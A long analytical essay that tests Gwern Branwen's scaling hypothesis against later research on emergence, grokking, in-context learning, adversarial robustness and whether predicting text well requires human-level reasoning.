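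*DeepSeek-V4* gives a more recent comparison of two models with similar designs, trained on almost the same amount of data (32 and 33 trillion tokens). Before any further training, the model with 1.6 trillion parameters answered 55.2% of questions correctly on a test of factual recall, against 30.1% for the one with 284 billion. On a well-known set of reasoning problems, it scored 87.5 against 86.9. The larger model scored about seven points higher on one coding test and one mathematics test, but slightly lower on two easier mathematics tests. Some of these tests leave little room for improvement. Even so, the extra size helped most with recalling facts, which is a less interesting improvement than the one the essay describes.

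Learning from the prompt has held up well, as the effect of one worked example on PaLM suggests. A basic form of it also appears in models much smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, though GPT-3's size may have made the ability useful. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 Transformers in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using its context after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

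### Robustness to attack

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, Branwen forecast two further blessings. One was adversarial robustness. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. Branwen expected the largest vision models to solve this problem without special defences. He relied on a theorem that a network needs far more parameters to fit its data smoothly than to fit it at all, but this implies only that size is necessary for robustness, not that it is sufficient. In 2025 he added a note to the forecast: "not yet proven, line of research abandoned", partly because the field had turned to small models.

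Researchers have kept measuring whether larger models are harder to fool. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that altered images fooled ResNet50, a fairly small classifier, nearly 50% of the time, and the much larger DINOv2-G less than 15% of the time. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the failure rate by about 13 percentage points. This looks like a blessing of scale, but mostly for tolerance of odd images, because the average covers random noise, masks, added objects and corrupted or restyled pictures. An attacker who searches for the weak points of one particular network is a harder test. The line also reaches a failure rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, which is not a realistic prediction.

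More data also helps when robustness has to be proven. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, and measures "certified" accuracy, the share of pictures for which a proof shows that no small alteration can fool the model. The best model of one type reached 78.1% with a million extra computer-generated images, but for that type the benefit of more data eventually faded unless the model grew too. This fits Branwen's view that everything has to grow together. However, researchers designed these networks to be robust, while Branwen forecast that ordinary large networks would become robust by themselves.

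Researchers who have fitted scaling laws for robustness are less hopeful. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates the best mix of model size and data for a given budget, using models with 6 to 316 million parameters. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews the work on vision and reports that more pretraining data and larger networks help, but that two groups who fitted such laws concluded that scale alone is not a full solution. Earlier results on language models conflict. The same paper points out that tests with a fixed attack can mislead because attackers can buy more compute too. Even if a model becomes more robust to last year's attack, attackers may still be improving faster.

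### Continual learning

Branwen also forecast in 2022 that continual learning would come naturally to networks that train online, meaning on new data as it arrives. Ordinary networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, so the forecast implies that large ones would forget much less. In his later, undated note, he describes the idea as strongly supported by research on scaling "but not used in practice yet".

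Practice in 2026 still differs from the forecast. *K2-Horizon* describes models that were trained in planned stages, each on a prepared dataset, and then released with fixed parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning only as a future direction, for which a longer context might provide a foundation. This doesn't refute the forecast, because a laboratory may have other reasons to avoid a product that changes every day, such as having to retest it after each change. The blessing remains a prediction about something developers have hardly tried at scale.

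### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Branwen's list also includes abilities that appear without anyone having designed them. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if large models have it and small ones lack it. "Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?" (2025) explains the stricter definition that followed, under which an ability counts only if it jumps at some model size and nobody could have extrapolated the jump from small models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use a similar definition.

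Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each digit right with the same independent probability. At 50% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. A graph of fully correct answers would stay near zero and then climb steeply, even if accuracy per digit improved gradually.

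*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this. Suppose a hidden score grows as z = a log s + b, where s is the scale and a and b are constants, and a benchmark records success only when z exceeds a threshold. The recorded ability then jumps from 0 to 1 even though nothing in the model has changed abruptly. On this view, a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump persists when the metric, prompt and subset of questions change, and if someone can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

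Some jumps in ability seem to persist even under smooth metrics, according to work cited in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. The review also describes an account in which a model stays at chance on a hard task until its pretraining loss falls below a certain value. If that is right, a forecaster who knew the value could use the loss curve to predict when the ability would appear, but so far people have learned such values by watching a model cross them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models too. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions a different explanation, that larger models are predictably better at using examples and following instructions, and that this general improvement shows up as a jump on particular tests.

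The dispute matters little for the essay, whose claim doesn't require abilities to appear suddenly. The claim is closer to another usage that *Large Language Models and Emergence* describes, in which "emergent" abilities are those that nobody explicitly trained. The metric also isn't arbitrary for the person using the model. A program with one wrong character may not run, so a tool can go from useless to useful quite quickly even if its accuracy per character rises smoothly.

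| Blessing | Evidence for | Evidence against | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable training | BigGAN and OpenAI Five; a single spike in *BLOOM* | Spikes in PaLM, *OPT* and *DeepSeek-V4*; sensitivity rises with size in Wortsman and colleagues | Failed as a simple claim; engineers supply the stability |
| Generalisation | CoinRun; most inverse-scaling curves later turned up | Four tasks still got worse with size on PaLM; recall gained more than reasoning in *DeepSeek-V4* | Held on the whole, with exceptions that are hard to foresee |
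| Learning from the prompt | GPT-3; one worked example reversed or halted declines on PaLM | Misleading examples fooled larger models more | Held; a basic form appears in small models |
| Abilities nobody designed | Arithmetic and translation in GPT-3 | Many sudden jumps depend on the metric | Held; how suddenly they appear is in dispute |
| Adversarial robustness | Failure rates fall as vision models grow | Scaling-law studies conclude that size is not a full solution | Partial gains; forecast unfulfilled |
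| Continual learning | Branwen reports support from scaling research | Developers still train in stages and release fixed models | Largely untried in practice |

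## Why would a larger network find more general solutions?

A network with billions of parameters can fit its training data in countless ways, including by memorising it. Yet large networks usually do better on new examples than small ones, the opposite of what classical statistics would lead you to expect. Branwen gives a short explanation, which he prefaces with "I would suggest". It draws on several lines of research, including the "lottery ticket hypothesis" that a large network contains a much smaller one that could perform the task alone.

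In Branwen's account, a large network contains many small sub-models that each fit the data differently. Many of them overfit, meaning that they learn accidental patterns in the training examples and make errors on other data. These errors differ between sub-models, so they average out, and the network as a whole favours simple solutions that can grow more complex as the data require. Averaging will not remove an error that most sub-models share, such as one caused by relying on the same shortcut.

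Branwen also thinks that "neural nets are lazy". Memorised answers and surface patterns are quickest to learn and easiest to represent, so training finds them first, and a small model with little data never gets past them. The network switches to a general rule once the data are so varied that memorising them takes up too much room, since the rule stays the same size however many cases it covers. Branwen thinks GPT-3 learned to learn in the same way. After enough slightly different tasks, one general method for picking up tasks takes up less room than a separate method for each. He supposes GPT-2 was too small to find such a method, or OpenAI hadn't trained it for long enough.

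### Memorising sums

Branwen uses addition as an example. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general procedure, so memorising takes less space at first. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, which would fit in that space. The table grows to a million entries for numbers of up to three digits, and to ten billion for numbers of up to five. The method children learn at school covers all of these sums with a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

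The switch is less inevitable than these counts suggest. The answers to a million three-digit sums take about 11 bits each, or 11 million bits in total, which is very little for a network with 175 billion parameters. The five-digit table would take about 180 billion bits, or roughly one per parameter. But a network only has to fit the sums in its training text. If each sum took ten tokens to write out, the table's ten billion sums would fill a third of GPT-3's training text, and ordinary web text contains far less arithmetic than that.

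The network may therefore learn a rule less because it lacks space for a table than because new sums keep appearing. GPT-3 was trained on most of its text no more than once, and a table doesn't help with a sum that hasn't come up before. Branwen mentions this only in passing. He puts more emphasis on the idea that a bloated sub-model would be "penalized", but doesn't say what imposes the penalty.

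### Grokking

Researchers have since watched small networks switch from memorising answers to using a general rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97. This is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when you multiply it by y. There are 9,312 problems (97 × 96), and the network trained on half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the symbols were related from the equations alone.

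The network got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving unseen problems until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking". The delay was long only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise at all. On a related task, when the network had between 25% and 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. With more data, performance on the training and unseen problems improved more or less together.

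Grokking shows that a network can move to a general rule even after it has fitted its training data almost perfectly. But on a more complicated formula, the network did not generalise at all within the allotted training time, even when it was trained on 95% of the table. The delay is also unlike anything in GPT-3's training, because a million steps at the usual batch size of 512 means more than 100,000 passes through the same equations.

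*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) identifies weight decay as a possible penalty. Engineers often add this term, which grows with the square of the parameters, to the loss. It pushes every parameter towards zero, so the network has to make its predictions with small parameters. The paper calls a mechanism inside the network "efficient" if it produces confident answers from small parameters.

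Suppose a network contains one mechanism that memorises and another that applies the rule. The memorising one develops faster, so it dominates at first. But each extra training example gives it more to store, which makes it less efficient, while the rule handles new examples correctly without changing. Above some critical number of examples, the rule is more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

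Varma and colleagues tested this with addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. Those networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The theory also predicted that a network could stop generalising after it had learned the rule. The researchers took networks that had learned the rule from all the sums and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from near perfect to near zero. The strength of the weight decay did not change that size. They saw the same collapse on many other tasks.

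They also expected that a network trained on close to the critical number of examples might end up with a mixture of the two mechanisms. Of 200 training runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended with middling accuracy. This result is weak, and their theory did not strictly require it, but together with the collapse it is good evidence that the two mechanisms compete.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues got their million-step result without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training similarly favours efficient mechanisms by itself. They also warn that realistic networks contain many mechanisms that vary widely in speed and efficiency. Modular arithmetic gives a sharp switch because there is nothing between memorisation, which is learned quickly, and the general rule, which is learned slowly. In a language model, the same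 competition might produce only gradual improvement.

Another explanation, in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), traces grokking to the overall magnitude of the parameters, since a network can fit its training data at magnitudes that give poor results on new data. The paper's experiments produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. Varma and colleagues consider this compatible with their own account, because large starting parameters would slow the general mechanism down. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and other simple statistical models too.

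These experiments support the part of Branwen's mechanism in which more data makes memorising harder. They provide much less evidence about the effect of network size, because the networks were tiny and the amount of data pushed them towards the rule.

### How many tasks does it take?

Experiments on learning from the prompt come closer to Branwen's claim about GPT-3, and some also vary the size of the network. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues made new tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random transformation and shuffling the labels. A Transformer was given a series of labeled images and had to label the next one. To do well on a scrambling not used in training, it had to learn from the examples in the prompt.

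Its behaviour depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them all and gained nothing from examples. With more, it used the examples to recognise which of its training tasks it was facing, so it improved only on those. Once there were at least 8,192 (2^13) tasks and the network was large enough, it also began to learn unfamiliar tasks. After 99 examples, it correctly labelled 74% of digits and 62% of images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures it had not trained on. It labelled only 19% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

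Kirsch and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier that saw only one image at a time. Larger versions could fit proportionally more tasks but never solved new ones, so size only helped them memorise. Learning from examples depended most on how much information the network could store while reading them. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, reached only 25% on the digits. This seems at odds with Branwen's confidence in recurrent networks, although the experiment was far smaller than anything he had in mind.

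Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a problem simple enough that the ideal answers can be calculated. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, **w**. The prompt gives up to 16 examples, each with an input **x** and an output y = **w**·**x** + noise, and the network must predict the next output. A perfect memoriser would assume that the hidden weights came from one of its training tasks, and would average the weights of those tasks, counting a task more the better it fits the examples. A general solver would allow for any weights, which leads to a standard method called ridge regression.

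With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformer behaved like the memoriser. With more tasks, it gradually became more like the general method. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of each task made it more specialised in the tasks it knew, while above that threshold the extra examples made it better at new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in several settings, including one that involves drawing balls from urns.

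The threshold was lower for a smaller network. A four-layer Transformer needed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth as many as the eight-layer one. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, though widening the larger one had no effect. The higher thresholds are what we would expect if networks are lazy, since a network with more room can keep memorising for longer. Kirsch and colleagues found that a network can also be too small to generalise. So extra size makes general solutions possible but also makes memorising easier, and the data must be varied enough to make the network generalise instead. Branwen's definition allows for this.

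The other surprising result from Raventós and colleagues fits Branwen's account less well. He expects a network to learn the general method because it gives a lower loss than the alternatives. But above the threshold, the Transformer learned the general method even though memorising would have given a lower training loss, so something else in the training favoured it. Adding weight decay lowered the threshold, which suggests that the other factor is a bias towards small parameters, but weight decay also made the predictions worse.

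General solutions may not last. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used artificial data that a network could predict either from the prompt or from facts stored in its parameters. Across a range of model sizes, learning from the prompt appeared first, then faded as the network came to rely on stored facts, while the training loss kept falling. This reverses the order in Branwen's story, where memorising comes first. Varma and colleagues report that learning from the prompt remained strong with weight decay, and they think it is another case of a general mechanism that is more efficient when there is enough data.

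These experiments let researchers count tasks exactly, which nobody knows how to do for the web. A page of text might contain one task or dozens, depending on how you divide it up. Raventós and colleagues hope that a moderate variety of text is enough for many unfamiliar language tasks, but their threshold of some 16,000 to 33,000 regression problems can't be converted into an amount of text. The experiments also don't show whether ordinary writing forces a network to learn general skills.

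### Does size itself favour simplicity?

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied real language models. They looked for a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model can do on new text than on its training text. Their limit has the form

gap ≤ C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + Q.

V is the vocabulary size, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and Q is the loss added by storing each parameter with only a few bits. C, the model's complexity per training token, is roughly the bits per parameter times the number of parameters, divided by the number of training tokens and converted to nats. In their example, with 20 training tokens and 3 bits per parameter, the limit is about 1.8 nats. That is a loose limit compared with a training loss of about 2 nats, but it is well below the 11 nats of random guessing.

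They tested the formula on Pythia, a family of open models, and found that Σ and Q shrank as the models grew. The two larger terms did not shrink, because C stays constant if data and parameters grow together and the number of bits per parameter is fixed. So they estimated how much information a model absorbs by adding up how far its loss during training exceeded its final loss. This upper estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. By this estimate, a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, absorbs about ten times as much information, or a tenth as much per token.

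This fits Branwen's idea that rules replace stored cases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the data grow with the model. The guarantee also covers only next-token prediction in contexts like those in training, so a model could satisfy it without being able to solve new kinds of problem. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why the models' complexity is so low.

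A preference for simplicity can also work against generality by keeping a network on a crude shortcut until it has enough data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that describes both a rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. With little data, a shortcut gives the shorter message. A more complex rule does so only when there is enough data for its better predictions to save more length than the rule adds. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks moved from shortcuts to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

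*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies a further gap in explanations like Branwen's. Classical theory proves that a model chosen from a simple enough set will probably do well on new data if it fits the training data. Explanations of modern networks rely instead on the simplicity of the particular model that training finds, and no equivalent proof connects that simplicity to generalisation. What counts as simple also depends on the network. The paper discusses an argument that the bias built into common networks suits image classification but not tables of data. Finzi and colleagues' limit partly fills the gap because it tightens when a trained model has a short description, but the description has to use a code fixed in advance.

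### Branwen's later theory

*The Scaling Hypothesis* now directs readers at the top to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which Branwen began in April 2024 and later revised, for more on why scaling works. The later essay argues that language models have mostly not made the switch to general solutions that he described in 2020. In his view, they rely on the nearest solution that works, a mass of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts, and larger models can memorise more. He writes that even GPT-4 had not learned true arithmetic, his own earlier example of a rule that scale would force a network to find.

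Branwen's new recipe would train an enormous network, with more than 10 trillion parameters and perhaps more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of very varied text. The learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall. High rates would "catapult" the network out of memorised solutions, and low rates would let it settle into better ones. He thinks human brains do something similar, which would explain why people forget so much yet generalise well from little experience.

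This theory substantially revises the 2020 account, in which the sheer amount of data pushed networks toward general solutions. Experiments on task diversity support the claim that variety matters more than quantity, but they also suggest that a larger network needs more variety before it stops memorising. Almost everything would therefore depend on the learning rate and other restraints. Branwen notes that there is essentially no research on language models of this size, and he labels his own confidence in the theory "unlikely". Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, says such theories are common but takes this one seriously because Branwen anticipated the rise of large language models so early. That is a good reason to test the theory, though Branwen's earlier success was in predicting what scaling would achieve, not in explaining why.

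Branwen suggests an inexpensive test in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% or so of arithmetic problems, train small models with and without the new schedule, and compare how quickly errors on those problems fall with scale. They would then look inside the better models for a working procedure for arithmetic. He thinks such a model might do worse on ordinary sums for much of its training, so anyone who judged it by its average score would probably give up too early.

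## Why would predicting text require intelligence, and does the argument go through?

On Branwen's account, a network keeps its memorised answers for as long as they work, so the data have to push it past them. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he argues that ordinary writing can do this, and calls the argument the "pretraining thesis". People constantly produce text that relies on logic, cause and effect, history, and the fact that objects go on existing when nobody is looking at them. All of this affects which word comes next. Set out in steps, the argument is:

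1. Human writing depends on human knowledge and reasoning, so a predictor that lacks them makes avoidable errors.
2. Training first removes the errors that are easiest to remove, such as bad spelling. Only harder skills can remove the rest.
3. A model that predicted every text as well as a person does would therefore understand what a person understands.
4. A large enough network, trained on enough text, will reach that level.

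If all four steps hold, training on prediction alone can produce general intelligence, or at least as much of it as people can put into writing. Branwen also builds an argument from a common criticism of AI, that only real reasoning can handle the endless rare cases in language or driving. If the critics are right, a model that handles those cases must be reasoning.

### The ladder of bits

Branwen illustrates the second step with a model that predicts text one character at a time. The table shows its loss falling from the level of random guessing to the level he assumes for people.

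| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 possible bytes are equally likely | Random symbols |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes | Gibberish made of letters and numbers |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | Correctly spelled nonsense |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other | Nonsense on a consistent topic |
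| About 2 | How words like "after" relate other words | Sentences that mean something |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns, imitation of genres | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Whatever people use to predict text | Text that nobody can tell from a person's |

For example, a model that has learned which names occur together will assign "W" a fair probability soon after "Jefferson". If "W" appears, the model can predict "ashington" with near certainty. Later it learns from many sentences like "Jefferson was President after Washington" that the order of the names matters too. Models that only count short sequences of words fall behind at about this point, because they can't keep track of details such as an open bracket.

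Branwen warns in a footnote that the numbers are only illustrative. He based them on watching small recurrent networks train, and GPT-3 predicts tokens instead of single characters.

Some direct evidence now supports the order of the steps. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and measured its loss at intervals. Its predictions from a short stretch of preceding text were soon nearly as good as they would ever be, while those from long stretches improved much more slowly. The order isn't strict, though. They also compared four models, three of which predicted almost equally well after 1,000 characters of context, but the models differed a good deal with fewer than 100. A model can evidently do well on long texts without mastering all the small-scale patterns.

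### "The last bits are deepest"

The hardest skills barely affect the loss. Branwen's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how pronouns work gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds 1 bit to its loss on the sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so always predicting the right pronoun would lower the loss by about 0.014 bits per character. Branwen puts the reduction at just under 0.02. Most sentences contain no such choice, so the average reduction over a whole book would be smaller.

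A skill lowers the average loss per character by the number of bits it saves each time it matters, multiplied by how often it matters. Knowing letter frequencies saves about 3 bits on every character. Suppose that remembering which people in a story have died also saves 3 bits, but only once in 10,000 characters. The average loss then falls by 0.0003 bits, although a reader would notice the difference at once.

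Branwen compares this with human conduct. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs. People differ mainly in rare decisions, and one such decision can put someone in prison. He therefore expects the final small gains in prediction to require most of what we call intelligence.

But the arithmetic depends on how rare a skill is, not how deep it is, so it applies to obscure facts too. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that says Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo. A model that has memorised his birthplace predicts the last word easily, while many readers can't. A network can lower its loss by storing millions of such facts. The last bits may therefore include a great deal of trivia as well as the deepest skills, and the loss alone doesn't show whether a network improved by memorising or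 by reasoning.

### Where the figure of 0.7 comes from

The human level on the ladder is Branwen's own estimate. Its main ancestor is an experiment by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 asked people to guess a text letter by letter and recorded how many tries they needed. If q₁ is the share of letters they got on the first try, q₂ the share on the second, and so on, then the text's entropy is at most

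−(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …).

Entropy is the average loss of an ideal predictor. If people guessed 80% of letters on the first try and the rest on the second, the entropy would be 0.72 bits per character. Shannon's experiment gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) summarises his result as about 1 bit and reports comparable estimates from language models.

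When a reader asked for the source of 0.7, Branwen replied that he had rounded down from several older estimates, including the bottom of Shannon's range, a later estimate of 0.8, and upper limits as low as 1.3. He argued that such experiments underrate people, who get little practice at the task and seldom face texts full of riddles or complicated chains of cause and effect. He wouldn't have been shocked if the true figure were 0.6.

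These are reasonable grounds for adjusting the estimate, but they don't determine by how much. Also, Shannon used people's guesses to estimate how predictable English is, so the lower end of his range, 0.6, is a limit on how well any predictor could do, not a score that anyone achieved. A person who had to state probabilities would normally do worse.

A repeat of the experiment in Ukrainian shows how much the human level depends on which humans you count. Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, showed 184 volunteers the first 70 characters of sentences from news articles and had them guess what followed. After discarding suspiciously good sessions and then the worst 65% of the rest, they got an upper limit of 1.20 bits per character, close to the 1.22 that an earlier team had found for English. The limit was 1.83 when they cut no sessions for poor performance, and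 0.90 when they cut the worst 80%.

Lavreniuk and colleagues also tested language models on the same articles, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training. Google's Gemma 3 improved from 0.98 bits per character with 1 billion parameters to 0.72 with 27 billion. (The models saw capitals and punctuation and the volunteers did not, so the comparison is rough.)

Models had reached 0.7 bits per character in English several years earlier. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports the loss of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on 19 kinds of text. Chinchilla scored below 0.7 bits per byte on 13 of them (a byte is one character in plain English text). Its scores ranged from 0.34 on computer code to 1.11 on mathematics exercises, so no single number could mark the human level for all text. Branwen had written that a model that got below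 0.7 and predicted every string as well as a person could replace people "in any kind of text-writing job". Chinchilla got below 0.7 on most kinds of text, but it plainly could not do all those jobs.

0.7 is not a natural floor either. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, whereas Shannon thought extra context stopped helping after about 100 characters. Poetry was harder to predict, and its loss did seem to level off.

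### People against models

A better approach is to have people and models predict the same text. Hardly any such comparisons existed in 2020, and Branwen's best guess, in a footnote, was that GPT-3's error was still about twice a human's. He admitted that the human figures behind this were patchy. One was a "perplexity" of 12, which means being as uncertain as if there were 12 equally likely next words. It came from a 2017 study in which people rated how human some sentences seemed, rather than predicting text. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extended it far beyond the data. Another figure came from an OpenAI blog post that gave no source.

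*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments run at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one, 60 people guessed the next token in random passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. The participants were Redwood staff and advisers and members of a Facebook group. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, did better than every participant.

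The researchers' original blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, puts GPT-3 at 49% instead of 56%, still far ahead of the participants. Practice made little difference. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may arise because tokens are sometimes odd fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, though this filter also often removed rare names, which people may have been worse at guessing.

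A model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the right token, so guessing the most likely token is not quite what models are trained for. People can't assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so the other experiment showed participants the start of a text and only two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from a small version of GPT-2. They chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. The researchers used 1,640 such answers to estimate the loss people would have. It was worse than the loss of GPT-2's smaller versions and even of a model with just two layers.

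This result is less reliable because the method assumes that everyone would give the same probabilities and heavily penalises overconfidence, and because some participants found the scoring hard to understand. The models also did better in the guessing game, which doesn't have these problems.

Several commenters on the blog post objected that the participants were beginners. When people call a program superhuman at Go, they are comparing it with players who have trained for years. One commenter thought the brain might predict language very well internally, even if a person can't express those predictions in an unfamiliar game on a website. Five hours of practice isn't enough to rule this out. However, the pretraining thesis requires a human level that can be measured and compared with a model's loss, and no measurement so far puts people ahead of GPT-3 on ordinary text.

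### Why better prediction did not mean better reasoning

GPT-2 did well at the guessing game even though it could barely keep a story consistent. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor must spread its probability over all the plausible ones. It has to estimate how often people write "big" instead of "large", for example, a choice that has little to do with whether a text makes sense.

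Memory also gives models an advantage over people. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained its Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A model can also look back at every earlier word in a text, so it easily predicts a minor character's name hundreds of pages after its last appearance. Until about 2022, models that predicted words better also gave better estimates of how long people spend reading each word. Since then the relationship has reversed, because the models easily predict many words that readers don't. The evidence that memory is the cause is still mostly correlational. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that stored knowledge may account for the models' lead over people, and that a model that predicts well may still plan poorly.

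Because the loss is an average, these advantages can hide serious failures. Suppose a model needs 0.1 fewer bits per character than a person because of its knowledge of names and wording. Over 10,000 characters, that is 1,000 fewer bits. If the model misunderstands the plot and needs 10 extra bits on each of five crucial words, its total is still 950 bits lower than the person's.

Joar Skalse, an AI researcher, argues in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023) that predicting text as well as people do is not enough for general intelligence. GPT-3, and even GPT-1, already predicted text better than people but could not answer questions as well. Skalse is responding to a simple version of the argument, which says that any problem that takes human-level intelligence can be posed as a question, and that answering a question is a case of predicting the next word. According to this version,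 language models are getting steadily better at prediction and will have general intelligence when they reach the human level, as they eventually will.

Skalse offers two ways to repair the argument:

- As a model approaches the limit of prediction, it will develop internal mechanisms for all or most of the tasks that intelligence involves. Engineers might have to extract those mechanisms to make use of them.
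- The limit itself is high enough that a model near it could do anything a person can, including answering questions, if someone simply gave it the right prompt.

Both replace the human level with the best possible prediction, a much more demanding standard. The forum post *quick thoughts on language models* describes the ideal predictor as one that models the thoughts behind a text, which the words only partly reveal. It would perform far better than any human, but the post adds that scaling current methods may not come anywhere near that performance.

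Branwen's own version is stronger than the one Skalse criticises. He imagines a model that predicts as well as you could "for every string", including riddles and mathematics lessons, not just on average. Such a model would have no hidden failures like the one in the example above, so the third step of his argument still holds. But you can't tell from a falling loss curve how close a model is to meeting this condition. You would have to test it on the difficult texts themselves.

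### Skalse's other objections

Skalse's imaginary lookup table would also eventually approach the limit of prediction, and so would decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The repaired argument therefore also needs the premise that language models get close enough with a practical amount of text and computing. The measured scaling laws support this premise because they show the loss falling at sizes people can afford, which nobody could show for the table. They don't show how low the loss must fall before a model can reason reliably.

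In the comments, Skalse suggested thinking of a language model as something like a giant "random forest", a collection of decision trees that vote. Such a system might write convincing text using a huge number of simple tricks, without anything resembling human reasoning. A commenter replied that intelligence might itself consist of many simple tricks, and thought it plausible that a large enough random forest could reach AGI. Skalse worried that such tricks would fail to generalise to unfamiliar situations, and the size of the collection doesn't settle whether they would.

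Skalse also objects that predicting text and doing science are different tasks. A language model learns to produce text that would be unsurprising on the internet, and it isn't obvious why that should let it design a new technology or run a company. The commenter answers that some internet text records people forming hypotheses and weighing evidence, and that a model that learned to reproduce those steps could chain them together to make discoveries. Skalse replies that many people once thought a chess program would need humanlike strategic concepts to beat the best players, but searching through possible moves was enough. There may be similar shortcuts to predicting scientific papers.

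The commenter also thought the objection would wrongly imply that people can't do science, since human brains learn from rewards such as food and sex, which are not science either. Skalse replied that other animals are good at getting food and sex without doing science, but conceded that the objection was one of the weaker arguments on the list. Still, it shows that the thesis needs evidence as well as logic. Research done by later AI systems is only indirect evidence, because developers also train those systems by reward.

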